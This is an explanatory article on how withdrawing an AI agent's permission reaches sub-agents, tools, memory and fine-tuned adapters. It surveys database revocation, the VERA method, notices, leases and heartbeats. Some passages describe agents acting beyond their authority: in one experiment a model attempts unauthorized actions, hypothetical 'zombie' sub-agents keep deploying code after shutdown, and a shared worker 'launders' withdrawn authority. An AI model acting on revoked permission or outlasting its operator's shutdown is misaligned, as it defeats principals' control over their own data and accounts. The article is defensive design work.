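# Withdrawing Permission from AI Agents: How Revocation Reaches Sub-agents, Tools, Memory and Trained Models

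## What is withdrawn, and what it must reach

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing steps and carrying them out with tools, such as reading a mailbox, comparing flights or paying for a room. It needs permission to do these things for someone, and the person or organisation that gives the permission is the principal. Principals sometimes decide to end a permission because a plan has fallen through or because they no longer trust the product. That decision is a withdrawal, and the technical or legal act that carries it out is a revocation.

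By the time someone withdraws an agent's permission, the agent may have handed work to other agents, left requests pending at other companies, saved notes and supplied training data for a model. Computer scientists have long studied revocation as part of access control, which governs who may do what to which resource. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, explain why agents are a harder case. In an ordinary distributed system, programmers fix in code which component calls which. An agent works out its steps while it runs, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read, so nobody can list in advance every place its authority will reach.

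### Dana, Omar and their assistants

Suppose Dana authorises an assistant, A, to arrange a work trip, and Omar authorises a different assistant, B, to arrange a separate trip. A delegates the search for a room to a hotel agent, E, and the flights to a travel agent, C. B also delegates its flights to C. A, B, C and E are all programs. C books seats through T, a booking tool that an airline runs on its own computers.

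```
Dana --> A --> E (hotels)
         A --> C (travel) --> T (airline's booking tool)
Omar --> B --> C
```

C and E are sub-agents, agents that received their task or authority from another agent. The drawing is a delegation graph, a record of who gave authority to whom. Dana and Omar are its roots, the principals where chains of delegated authority begin, and two chains meet at C.

A makes 20 tool calls a second and keeps notes on what it reads in Dana's mail. Its developer has used transcripts of A's work to train an add-on for a language model, and another company has copied the add-on. At 10:00 Dana withdraws permission.

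A can read Dana's mail without her password because it holds an access token. This is a type of credential, a digital object that a tool accepts as proof of permission. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines an access token as "a string representing an access authorization issued to the client", where the client is the software that wants access. After Dana approves, her mail provider issues the token to A, which sends it with each request. Because A has its own token, the provider can cancel it without affecting Dana's password or her other apps. But many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

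Whatever A reads goes into its context window, the text that a language model can draw on while it writes a reply. *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, compares it to a "working memory" and counts the results of tool calls as part of it. The largest windows listed there hold a million tokens (here, fragments of text, often whole words, not access tokens). A message that A opened at 9:15 can therefore still be in the window at 10:00. When a conversation nears the limit, the software can replace the older part with a summary, which may include details of the message.

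A's notes outlast the window because A saves them in a database, each with an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the text. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* gives a default length of 1,536 numbers for one of the company's models. A small distance between two lists suggests that the texts are closely related. When A needs Dana's seat preference, the database compares lists and returns the note with the nearest one.

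The add-on is an adapter, a small set of numbers added to a language model. The model computes its replies with billions of such numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller collection of examples, in this case A's transcripts, so that the model behaves more like them. To save computing power, developers often leave the base weights unchanged and train only the adapter. *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, a guide from the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, describes adapters as "convenient to share, store, and load". That also makes them easy for another company to copy.

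Notes, summaries, embeddings and adapters are derived artifacts, which a person or program made from permitted data. A derived artifact's lineage is the record of which items went into it. Without that record, an adapter's owner would struggle to tell whether Dana's mail was used to train it.

### Three permissions

Dana's withdrawal may end up to three permissions. Authority to act lets A open her mailbox, send messages and make bookings in her name. Permission to hold or use information covers what A has already read and written down. Permission to keep what a model learned covers the adapter. Revoking one can leave the others in force.

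Authority and information also travel by different routes. For this reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) keeps the delegation graph separate from a graph that records where content came from and where it can flow. The company with the copied adapter appears only in the content graph, because Dana never authorised it and no agent delegated anything to it. Even a complete search of the delegation graph would miss it.

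Suppose one of the messages A read contained the password to Dana's frequent-flyer account. At 10:00 the mail provider cancels A's token, so A can no longer open the mailbox. But the password is still in A's context window, and the airline will accept it from anyone who types it in. Dana therefore still has to change her password, even though the revocation worked as designed.

There may be several copies of a credential by the time it is revoked. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces a secret from an agent's context into conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, error messages and code the agent writes. A long-lived credential that spreads this far can be used outside the original agent and company. Secrets also enter the context by accident. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang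 and Liu, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that developers add to agents. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities found. Agent frameworks feed a program's printed output into the context window, so a line that a developer left in for testing can expose a key to the model.

A theft in August 2025 shows the same gap at the scale of whole companies. Attackers obtained access tokens belonging to Drift, an application from the company Salesloft, and used them to export data from many businesses' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers had already searched the exported records for passwords and for keys to other cloud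 services. Customers were advised to search their own records for such secrets and replace every one they found. Revoking a token has the same limited effect in Dana's case, although no theft is involved.

One defence is to keep credentials away from the agent. In the design that Kenney and colleagues tested, the agent names the service it wants and a trusted component outside the agent adds the credential to the request. An authenticated request to the code-hosting site GitHub succeeded, and they found no copy of the credential in the places they searched inside the agent's environment. All 16 security probes had the expected result, though this was a small test by a company of its own product. The design would not have protected a password written in the text of Dana's mail. It also doesn't change what the agent is permitted to do, so an agent that holds no credentials can still order a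 destructive operation that its permission covers.

Consumer account settings also distinguish continuing access from data already shared. According to Google's help page for account holders, an app loses access to a user's data once the user revokes it, but the user may need to ask the app's maker to delete the data it already has. Google also lets people share a one-time, static copy of some data. An app that receives such a copy holds the data but has no continuing access to revoke.

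A user can withdraw permission to train without withdrawing other permissions. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, a consumer who switches off model training can keep using Claude, the company's assistant, and Anthropic will leave both new and stored chats out of future training, though it may still use chats flagged by safety filters for safety work. Switching off training does not remove data from training runs that have already started or from models that have already finished training. A similar switch would keep Dana's mail out of the next adapter but leave the existing one unchanged.

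### Ending future use and undoing past effects

Even within a single permission, revocation can only prevent future actions. How much it can prevent depends on how far each operation has got, as Zhou and Zhang set out. Cancelling A's token blocks future reads of the mailbox. Data that A has already stored needs separate controls on its use and release. A request that C has submitted to T will go ahead unless the airline helps to stop it, and a message that has reached its recipient cannot be recalled.

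If E booked a room at 9:50, the booking still stands after Dana withdraws permission at 10:00. She may be able to cancel it, but cancelling is a new act, and A and E no longer have her authority to do it. Dana must either cancel it herself or leave someone a narrow permission to clean up. Disclosure, however, can't be cancelled. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes checking an agent's authority at the last moment before an action takes effect, and explicitly excludes information already disclosed from what the check can protect.

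Withdrawing permission stops future use only if something checks whether the permission still holds. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) compares three moments when a system might check. If Dana's mail provider checks only when A starts work in the morning, A keeps reading after 10:00. If it checks at every read, it blocks the next one and leaves A with a half-finished itinerary. If the check comes just before delivery, nobody receives the itinerary, but A has read the mail for nothing. Tallam treats the choice as a matter of policy, with no single right answer, and also asks what should happen to results that an agent derived from data before losing access to it, which a check on reading cannot settle.

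### Four questions at 10:00

E should stop, because its only permission came from Dana through A. C should stop working for Dana but continue working for Omar. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) studies this same structure, in which two agents delegate to a third, and describes two errors. The first is over-revocation, the removal of authority that should have survived. Revoking the authority of every agent below A, for example, would shut C down, and Omar would lose his flights. The second is under-revocation, in which an agent keeps authority that should have ended. If A's company can cancel only the delegations in its own registry, this may happen to an agent further down the chain at another company. Avoiding both errors requires a rule about which routes from a root still count.

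Revocation delay is the time between a revocation and the moment a given tool or agent refuses to act on the old permission. It can differ from one to the next, so the mail provider may refuse at once while T, at another company, goes on accepting requests. Even short delays matter with agents because they can make many calls a second. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates the number of unauthorised calls by multiplying the calls per second by the lifetime of a token that nobody checks until it expires. Over 60 seconds, a person making one request a second could make 60 unauthorised calls, and software making 10,000 a second could make 600,000. At 20 a second, A could make up to 1,200, but would reach that number only if every call relied on Dana's permission.

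Revoking a permission may not stop an action already under way. Suppose C sent T a request for Dana's seat at 9:59 and has heard nothing back. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar case, with a shared worker in C's position. The operator receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the token and sees the local program exit, but a remote queue has already accepted the job and the booking can still go through. Every action has a commit point, after which it goes ahead without any further permission check. Before that point, it can be stopped by a fence, which is a barrier at the tool that rejects every later request made under a retired permission. Effects that have already occurred remain, and Zhu and Wang call them "historical facts". Dana may not know for some time whether her booking passed its commit point before it could be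 stopped. Zhou and Zhang point out that revocation blocks a second attempt without settling whether the first one succeeded. Somebody has to ask the airline. If the first attempt did succeed, whether a booking made before the news arrived still binds Dana is a legal question.

A and its developer used Dana's data to make the notes and their embeddings, perhaps a summary in a context window, and the adapter, which is now in at least two places. Data protection law may require some of the holders to delete what they have. For an adapter, that means discarding it, retraining it without Dana's data, or attempting machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that chosen data no longer influences it. The company that copied the adapter would have to do this separately, and Dana may not know that the company exists.

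## Which agents lose authority when one delegation is withdrawn

Whether C should stop when Dana withdraws depends on where else its authority comes from. Database designers faced the same problem in the 1970s, once several people could give one user access to the same table. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes how System R, a database IBM was then developing, dealt with it. Whoever creates a table can grant other users privileges on it, such as reading or deleting rows, and can let them pass those privileges on. Anyone who has granted a privilege can later revoke it.

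### Revocation in shared databases

Griffiths and Wade define revocation as leaving everyone with the privileges they would have had if the revoked grant had never happened. This makes revocation recursive. Suppose Ann creates a table and grants Xia every privilege on it, and Xia passes them all to Yusuf. When Ann revokes her grant, Yusuf loses his privileges too, because without Ann's grant Xia would have had nothing to pass on.

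The rule is harder to apply when a user has received privileges from several sources. In Griffiths and Wade's example, with names replacing the original letters, Ann, Ben and Cara each grant Xia some privileges on a table of employees, and Xia grants three privileges to Yusuf.

| Time | Grant | Read | Insert | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Ann to Xia | yes | yes | no |
| 20 | Ben to Xia | yes | no | yes |
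| 25 | Xia to Yusuf | yes | yes | yes |
| 30 | Cara to Xia | yes | no | yes |

At time 35 Ben revokes everything he gave Xia. She can still read, insert and delete, because Ann and Cara between them granted her all three privileges. Yusuf can still read and insert, because Xia had both privileges from Ann before she passed them on. But he can no longer delete, because Xia's only remaining delete privilege came from Cara at time 30, after Xia's grant to him at time 25. If Ben had never granted Xia the delete privilege, she could not have passed it on at that time.

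Checking only whether Xia still has the privilege from somebody fails when grants run in a circle. Suppose Ann grants a privilege to Xia, Xia grants it to Yusuf, and Yusuf grants it back to Xia. After Ann revokes the first grant, Xia and Yusuf each still have a grant from the other, but neither has a route back to Ann. The circle shows up in the timestamps, because Yusuf's grant to Xia came after Xia's grant to Yusuf, which made it possible. Griffiths and Wade's algorithm deletes the revoked grant, finds the earliest grant of the same privilege that the user still has, and deletes any grants of it that the user made before that time. It then does the same for each recipient of a deleted grant.

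Lecture slides from Purdue University describe later, looser variants of the rule that ignore the timestamps to avoid long cascades. Under these variants, a user's grants to others stand as long as the user has the privilege from anyone, so Yusuf could still delete.

The original mechanism also mishandled repeated grants. If Xia granted Yusuf the same privilege twice, System R kept only the earlier time. Ronald Fagin showed in 1978 that this could deny people privileges they should have had. Suppose Xia receives a privilege from Ben at time 10 and grants it to Yusuf at 20, then receives it from Cara at 30 and grants it to Yusuf again at 40. The database keeps only the grant to Yusuf at 20. When Ben revokes his grant, Xia's only remaining grant is the one from Cara at 30. Because that is later than 20, the algorithm takes the privilege away from Yusuf, even though Xia already held it from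 Cara when granting it again at 40. Fagin corrected the mechanism by recording both grants, and proved that the corrected version works.

### How far a revocation should go

A cascade sometimes deletes grants that should remain. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) gives the example of an employee who is promoted. When her employer revokes the privileges that went with her old job, the cascade deletes every grant she made while she held it, and somebody has to issue them all again. Bertino and colleagues proposed a second kind of revocation that leaves such grants in place. They also proposed explicit denials, which block a permission without deleting it. Without a denial, another administrator could grant the same access again by mistake.

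In 2001 Åsa Hagström and co-authors classified options like these by three independent choices. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) describes what each choice does, which Dana's agents can illustrate.

Propagation is the choice of how far a revocation spreads. If Dana revokes A's permission globally, E loses its permission too, because it came through A. If she revokes it locally, only A loses permission, and the system replaces A's grant to E with one directly from Dana. Cramer and colleagues explain that the better option depends on the reason for revoking. The people an employee authorised can usually carry on after she moves to a new post, but if she abused her rights, the grants she made are suspect as well.

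Dominance concerns permissions that the same agent has from other grantors. Suppose Dana had authorised E directly as well as through A, and now revokes her direct grant. A weak revocation leaves E with the permission it has from A, while a strong one also removes that permission, because A's authority depends on Dana. A strong revocation by Dana could not remove B's grant to C, because B's authority comes from Omar.

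Resilience is the choice between deleting a permission and blocking it with a denial. Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum (2019), in *Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"*, give two reasons to prefer a denial. A denial can make the revocation last even if somebody grants the permission again, but only where denials override grants. It can also suspend a permission, so that lifting the denial restores the earlier arrangement.

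With two options for each choice, there are eight kinds of revocation. Dana's withdrawal at 10:00 fits the kind called a weak global delete, which removes her grant to A and the grants further down that depended on it, but leaves alone whatever other people have granted.

Cramer and Casini point out in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* that strong revocations can have odd results when two actions happen close together. Suppose Dana has authorised A and E separately, and A is about to delegate to E as well. If Dana revokes A's permission with a strong global delete before A delegates, E keeps the permission she gave it. If A delegates first, E loses everything, including the permission Dana gave it directly. Between programs that make 20 calls a second, the outcome could depend on a few milliseconds. A weak global delete gives the same result in either order.

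Cramer and Casini also describe a revocation by someone who later proves untrustworthy. If that person used a strong delete, the permission was removed from the records, and taking away the person's powers does not restore it. They would instead carry out every strong revocation as a denial that stops counting once its issuer loses the right to make one.

### The agents that lose every route

System R kept all its grants in one set of records. A delegation graph for agents may run through several companies and have several roots, as Dana and Omar's does. VERA, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, decides who loses authority in such a graph by looking for surviving routes. Let G be the graph, let e be the arrow that someone withdraws, and let reach(G) be the set of all points that can be reached from a root by following arrows. Then

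```
points that lose authority = reach(G) minus reach(G without e)
```

To find which agents lose authority, a program lists everything with a route from a root, deletes the arrow for the withdrawn delegation, and makes the list again. The agents missing from the second list are those for which every route from a root used the deleted arrow.

At 9:59, A, B, C, E and T all have a route from Dana or Omar. Deleting the arrow from Dana to A takes authority away from A and E. B, C and T keep theirs because the route from Omar runs through B to C and then to T. If Dana instead keeps A and tells it only to stop using C, that deletes the arrow from A to C, and all five keep their authority.

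Many systems use a simpler method, a tree cascade, which removes the agent at the end of the withdrawn arrow and everything below it.

| Withdrawn arrow | VERA removes | A tree cascade removes |
|---|---|---|
| Dana to A | A, E | A, C, E, T |
| A to C | nobody | C, T |
| A to E | E | E |
| Omar to B | B | B, C, T |

The two methods give the same result when each agent has a single source of authority. If agents share a helper, a tree cascade revokes too much authority, as it does with C and T in the top row.

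Under-revocation happens at company borders. If E runs at a different company from A, a cascade through the registry of A's company does not reach E. Liu and colleagues point out that familiar revocation tools have similar limits. In Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, deleting a role binding affects only one namespace, a subdivision of the installation. OAuth revokes a token at the server that issued it.

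To apply the rule across companies, a tool needs evidence about delegations made elsewhere. In VERA, each company signs the delegations its agents make, and the company at the receiving end signs a complete list of the delegations its agent has accepted. Without that list, someone could hide B's delegation to C and make it appear that C had lost its last route. In a test, the checking software rejected all 40 such forgeries. For a graph of 2,000 points, working out who loses authority took about two milliseconds, and checking the signed proof took just under half a second. A tool does this work when it receives a revocation, and can then use the stored result for each call.

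VERA and System R can disagree because VERA ignores when each delegation happened. Suppose C delegated to T at 9:00, when its only authority came from A, and B delegated to C at 9:30. Under Griffiths and Wade's rule, Dana's withdrawal at 10:00 would cancel C's delegation to T, because C's remaining authority dates only from 9:30. Omar's flights would stop until C delegated to T again. Under VERA, the delegation stands because there is now a complete route from Omar to T. That seems better for Omar, who hasn't withdrawn his own permission. It also means that a delegation can remain valid after the authority that first justified it has ended.

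### Two withdrawals at once

Suppose Dana tells A to stop using C, and Omar tells B to do the same at the same time. Two servers handle the requests, each using a copy of the graph from before either withdrawal. The server handling Dana's request finds that C still has a route through B, so it removes no agents. The other server finds that C still has a route through A, so it removes none either. C and T keep running even though the two withdrawals have cut both routes.

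Each server computed its own answer correctly, but combining the answers gave the wrong result. Both lists were empty, so the combined list was empty too, but deleting both arrows before looking for routes leaves no route to C or T. For any set R of withdrawn arrows, the correct calculation is therefore reach(G) minus reach(G without R). Handling the requests one after another would also work here if the second server saw the first change.

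Liu and colleagues sampled 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals in randomly generated graphs. In about 21% of cases, checking each withdrawal separately and combining the results missed at least one agent that lost authority. Random graphs are a poor guide to how often companies will face this problem, and the researchers treat it as a corner case. But they note that it arises in emergencies, when somebody revokes all the permissions under a stolen key or closes down a whole project.

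### Testing VERA on agent workflows

Liu and colleagues tested VERA with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents into workflows. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, collecting 500 traces of which agent called which. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one source of authority, and in eight of them, agents from different companies shared a helper.

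They then replayed withdrawals on the recorded graphs. In 320 cases, the withdrawn delegation was to a shared agent that also had authority through another route. VERA kept the shared agent running in every case, while a tree cascade always shut it down. Across a wider set of 1,960 withdrawals, a cascade confined to one company's records gave the right result 49% of the time. It failed in all 880 cases where authority had to end across a company border.

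The perfect score shows only that the program applied VERA's rule correctly, because Liu and colleagues also use that rule to define the right answer. The failures of the simpler methods are more informative, because they show that both errors arise in graphs recorded from running agent software. But the workloads were controlled, and the 20 repeats of each combination were near copies, so there are effectively 25 examples rather than 500.

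Applications by other developers give some support. Liu and colleagues extracted 47 graphs from the code of 28 LangGraph applications, and 31 had a point with more than one incoming arrow. The method needs graphs without loops, and only 18 of the 47 qualified. In those 18, a tree cascade gave a different answer from VERA for 55% of the arrows. However, the graphs show the order in which components can run, not who has given permission to whom.

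The rule also assumes that any one surviving route is enough for an agent to keep its authority. Suppose Dana's employer requires both her approval and her manager's before an agent can spend more than £1,000. If the manager withdraws approval, the agent should lose that permission, but VERA would let it continue because the route from Dana survives. Liu and colleagues say that such policies need a different calculation. Their own calculation also doesn't cover notifying agents, so it can establish that E should stop without E being told.

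### Why a list of current permissions is not enough

To apply VERA's rule, a system has to keep the arrows. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that a list of who may do what at the moment, though simpler to keep, cannot support correct decisions after a revocation. An agent may end up with little more than such a list once software has condensed a long conversation into a summary.

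A list of current permissions isn't enough to determine which agents must stop when one delegation is withdrawn. In one version of Dana's morning, she authorises A to look for hotels, and A authorises E. In another, Dana also authorises E herself. At 9:59 A and E may both search in either version, so the lists are identical. When Dana withdraws A's permission at 10:00, E must stop in the first version, because its authority came only through A, but may continue in the second. Recording who can reach whom through delegation doesn't help either, because in both versions Dana can reach A and E, and A can reach E.

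Choi and colleagues extend this to any number of agents. They start with N agents in a line behind one principal, each getting its authority from the one before, and add shortcuts, which are delegations that skip at least one place in the line. A shortcut doesn't change who can reach whom, because the line already connects everybody, but it can affect who keeps authority after a later revocation. If someone revokes every other delegation into an agent, that agent keeps its authority only if the shortcut exists.

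A line of N agents plus the principal has N(N+1)/2 pairs in which one party comes before the other. N of these pairs are the links of the line itself, and the other N(N−1)/2 are possible shortcuts. Each shortcut may or may not exist, so a system that must answer every future question correctly needs at least one bit of memory for each. Ten agents require at least 45 bits, enough to distinguish about 35 trillion delegation graphs that all produce the same chart of who can reach whom.

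Forty-five bits fit in six bytes, so storage is not an obstacle, but there is no reason to include them in a summary written to describe the present. If permissions could never be revoked, ten bits would be enough to record which of ten agents have a given permission. With unrestricted delegation and revocation, the number of bits needed grows with the square of the number of agents, to roughly 100 for ten agents.

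One way to reduce it is to limit how many agents may delegate the same permission to any one agent. But with a limit of one, C could not receive the permission from both A and B. If C received it from A, Dana's withdrawal would also end C's work for Omar.

A system that keeps only part of the information must sometimes be wrong, and Choi and colleagues calculate a minimum error rate. They assume that each shortcut has a 50% chance of existing, and that the system learns which one matters only after it has chosen what to keep. By their formula, a system that keeps half of the information will get at least 11% of its decisions wrong on average. Going back to the original records can lower that figure, but more computing power can't.

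### Letting a model remember who may do what

Choi and colleagues also tested language models on paired cases. The two cases in a pair had the same current permissions and ended with the same revocation and the same question, but had opposite right answers. A model scored only if it got both right. Four models with downloadable weights read extracts of at most 256 tokens from the record of events. Three got none of the 16 pairs right, and the fourth got two. When trusted software also supplied the correct decision, the scores rose to 15 or 16 out of 16. With a dummy lookup that returned nothing from the permission records, every model scored zero.

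These scores don't measure how well the models reason. In a related test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the extracts for the two cases in each pair were identical, so nobody could have answered both correctly from them. GPT-5.6 got none of 32 pairs right from the extracts and 30 right from the full history. The near-perfect scores came when the models were given a trusted decision and only had to use it.

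Another experiment comes closer to how an agent with a memory works. Two of the models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, read eight batches of events and updated their own notes after each, keeping them within 1,024 tokens. They then read a revocation and answered a question. Out of 96 pairs, Qwen got 57 right from its own notes and 94 from an exact record of the permissions. Gemma got 61 and 88. The exact record would have fitted within the limit every time, so the models did not fail for lack of space. Part of the gap may come from the instructions, which described the notes as possibly incomplete and the exact record as complete.

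Some notes were unusable. Gemma, for example, kept delegations but dropped the earlier grants they depended on. Gemma also gave wrong answers when its notes were adequate. In the cases about expired permissions, its notes contained enough to pass a set of fixed tests in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

An agent's mistake matters less if something else checks the action. In one run of 128 cases, Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions, and all eight went ahead because the system treated the permission check as advice. Qwen did no better in a separate run, where it again attempted eight unauthorized actions, but a gate that consulted a trusted record blocked them all.

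The experiments used invented cases and only a few models, and newer models may well keep better notes. But a model can't recover a delegation that its notes left out unless it can consult the original record. It is safer to keep the delegation graph outside the model and have trusted software make the decision. That software also needs the full graph because, as Choi and colleagues point out, moving the record out of the model doesn't make it smaller. If T checked C's requests against a bare list of current permissions, it would have the same problem as a model with a poor summary.

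### C's unfinished work for Dana

Under VERA's rule, C keeps its authority after 10:00, but it still has unfinished work for Dana, which Omar's support doesn't cover. Zhu and Wang warn that leaving a shared worker in place without changing the recorded basis for its work could "launder" the withdrawn authority. For example, C might complete Dana's booking with a permission that came from Omar, and T would receive a valid request.

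Griffiths and Wade had noticed a version of this problem in System R. Suppose Ann grants Xia a privilege so that Xia can pass it to Yusuf, and Ben then independently grants Xia the same privilege. If Xia passes it on after that, Ann can't take it away from Yusuf by revoking her grant, because Ben's grant keeps Yusuf's privilege valid. Ann also can't predict this result, because she can't look up the grants Xia has received from others. Griffiths and Wade's solution was to let users label their grants. If Ann and Xia give their grants the same label, revoking Ann's also removes Xia's grant to Yusuf, regardless of Ben's grant.

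The same idea would work for Dana. If A's delegation to C and C's delegation to T both carried a label for her trip, her withdrawal would end them and leave Omar's alone. VERA's records could support something similar, because each includes the customer and the resource as well as the two agents. In a graph drawn only for Dana's trip, Omar isn't a root, so deleting the arrow from Dana to A leaves no route to C or T.

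However, labelling a delegation is of little use if the requests made under it aren't labelled too. If C uses a single credential at T for all its customers, T can't tell whether a request to book a seat is for Dana or for Omar. In Zhu and Wang's design, each piece of work therefore includes a record of which root supports it.

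## How tools and sub-agents learn that a permission has ended

E should stop and C should drop Dana's work, but at 10:00 both agents still hold credentials that tools will accept until something makes the tools refuse them. Engineers have six main ways to make tools refuse a credential. These differ in how long they take and in what happens when a network fault cuts a tool off from the company that issued the credential.

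It helps to tell agent E as well, so that it can clean up after itself. E may ignore the message if it is faulty or hijacked, but a tool that refuses E's credential stops it either way.

### Checking with the issuer at every use

The most direct method is for a service to ask the issuer whether a token is still valid each time the service receives it. In OAuth this is called introspection. When A requests a message, the mailbox service sends A's token to the provider's authorization server, the program that issues and records tokens. The server's reply includes a field called "active". If it is false, the mailbox service refuses the request.

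Once the server has recorded Dana's withdrawal, the next check fails, so the revocation delay is close to zero. But each call requires an extra exchange of messages. A alone would cause 20 checks a second, and a busy tool may serve thousands of agents. Tools therefore often cache the answer, meaning they store it and reuse it for a while. If the mailbox service reuses each answer for 60 seconds, A can keep reading for up to a minute after Dana withdraws permission.

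If the tool can't reach the issuer, it must refuse everyone or accept everyone. Refusing, which engineers call failing closed, would stop Omar's work as well as Dana's. Accepting, or failing open, would let A carry on for as long as the fault lasts.

### Pushed notices

The issuer can also notify tools and sub-agents directly that a permission has ended. OAuth has had a revocation standard since 2013, but it covers only the first step, in which the software holding a token asks the authorization server to cancel it. *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) points out that the standard has no way to notify tools or sub-agents afterwards, and that cancelling an agent's token leaves its sub-agents' tokens valid.

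The Shared Signals Framework fills part of this gap. It comes from the OpenID Foundation, an industry body that maintains standards for online sign-in. The framework lets one company send signed security events to another, which receives them as they happen or collects them at intervals. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines what the events mean, such as the end of a session. After Dana's withdrawal, the company that issued C's credential for her trip could send the airline an event. The airline would check the signature, store the event and pass it to the program that checks requests to T.

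That last step can fail without the sender noticing. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested it on 16 rented servers. Eight of them were gateways, which check an agent's calls before passing them to a tool, and two receiving programs each served four gateways. In normal conditions the notice reached all eight gateways, and they refused all 225 test calls. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiving program and its gateways. That program still stored the notice and returned the same success code as before, but its four gateways let through all 112 calls assigned to them.

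The researchers had decided in advance how many calls to send to the disconnected gateways, so the figure of 112 doesn't show how often notices fail. In another test, they used an agent that chose its own next step after each result. When the gateways enforced the notice, they refused all 31 calls the agent made after the revocation. When the connection was blocked, 344 calls went through, and 145 changes to files or databases followed.

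Liu, Yu and Zhang prove that nobody can confirm a revocation from evidence that stops at the receiving program. They would require a receipt from every gateway, then a separate check that no forbidden change occurred during a set period. A gateway that has lost all contact can't send a receipt, so the sender can tell from the missing receipt that something is wrong. But the gateway will keep accepting the old permission because no notice can reach it.

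A notice can also go to the agent's side. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design that keeps an agent's keys in secure hardware and destroys them when a Shared Signals notice arrives. The agent's tokens work only with a signature from the right key, so destroying the keys makes any leftover tokens useless, even at a tool that received no notice. If the notice doesn't reach the hardware, the keys remain.

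### Expiry and leases

A credential with an end time expires without anyone having to notify the tool. The issuer writes the time into the token, and the tool compares it with its own clock. A must get a new token before the old one expires, and after 10:00 the issuer refuses to supply one. Computer scientists use the term "lease" for a right that lapses unless someone renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton described leases in 1989 as a way to keep copies of files consistent across a network.

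A withdrawal takes effect when the current token expires. With a five-minute token, the delay is at most five minutes, and about two and a half on average if withdrawals come at random moments. The main advantage over notices is that a network fault can't lengthen this delay. But a fault can interrupt work for people who have withdrawn nothing. If B can't reach the issuer to renew its token, Omar's work stops within five minutes.

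Many tokens last much longer than that. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives 15 to 60 minutes for OAuth access tokens. It describes a hypothetical coding assistant that starts 50 sub-agents with one-hour tokens, then begins producing code with security flaws. After the operator shuts the assistant down, the sub-agents, which Deochake calls zombie agents, can go on submitting and deploying the code until their tokens expire.

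Each sub-agent's credential in a chain also has to expire no later than its parent's. If E's token could outlast A's, E could keep working after A's token expired. Some proposed credential formats therefore enforce this limit.

### A limited number of uses

A program can do a great deal in a minute, so an issuer can limit a credential by number of uses instead of by time. Suppose A receives a credential that is good for 50 calls. After the 50th, A has to ask for a new one, which the issuer will refuse if Dana has withdrawn permission. A can therefore make at most 50 calls after the withdrawal, however fast it runs, and usually fewer because it will already have used some. If the network fails, A can make its remaining calls and must then stop.

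If a permission ends after a set number of uses, such as 50, something other than the agent has to count them, because a hijacked agent could misreport the number. A single tool can keep its own count. Tools at several companies would need to share a counter, since otherwise each might allow 50 uses. An issuer would also want to add an expiry date, because a slow agent could still have a few uses left weeks later.

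Smaller budgets mean more frequent renewals. Parakhin puts the extra work at 2% for a budget of 50 and 10% for a budget of 10, if a renewal takes as long as one step of the agent's schedule.

Budgets also add up, so if A, C and E each hold a 50-use credential for Dana, they can make 150 calls between them. Agents that copy themselves can make this worse. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two modified successors. Each successor stays within the original limit, but together they can spend 200.

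In Zhu and Wang's design, an agent that splits in two must divide its remaining budget between its successors, and a central ledger records each agent's share. *Provable Authority* (2026) also enforces an overall limit, by reserving part of it before issuing a credential for a single action. Both designs control the total, but they require contact with a central record before each protected action. The agent therefore can't work for a while without contacting anyone, which is the main advantage of a budget.

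### Heartbeats from parent to child

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. In Deochake's proposed system, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials (HBHC), a sub-agent's credential works only with a recent heartbeat from its parent.

A creates a key for E from its own secret key and gives E a credential tied to A's heartbeats, which are signed messages that A sends to E every ten seconds. Each heartbeat contains the number of the current ten-second interval. Tools store A's public heartbeat key, which lets them check A's signature but not forge it. When E calls a tool, the tool replies with a random number, and E signs that number together with the latest heartbeat. The tool checks both signatures, compares the interval number with its own clock, and refuses E if the heartbeat is too old.

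When A stops, its heartbeats stop too, and E's credential soon becomes useless without any message to the tool. The longest possible delay is

```
freshness window + heartbeat interval + clock error
```

where the freshness window is the greatest age at which tools will accept a heartbeat. With Deochake's recommended ten-second interval, the worst case is 40 seconds.

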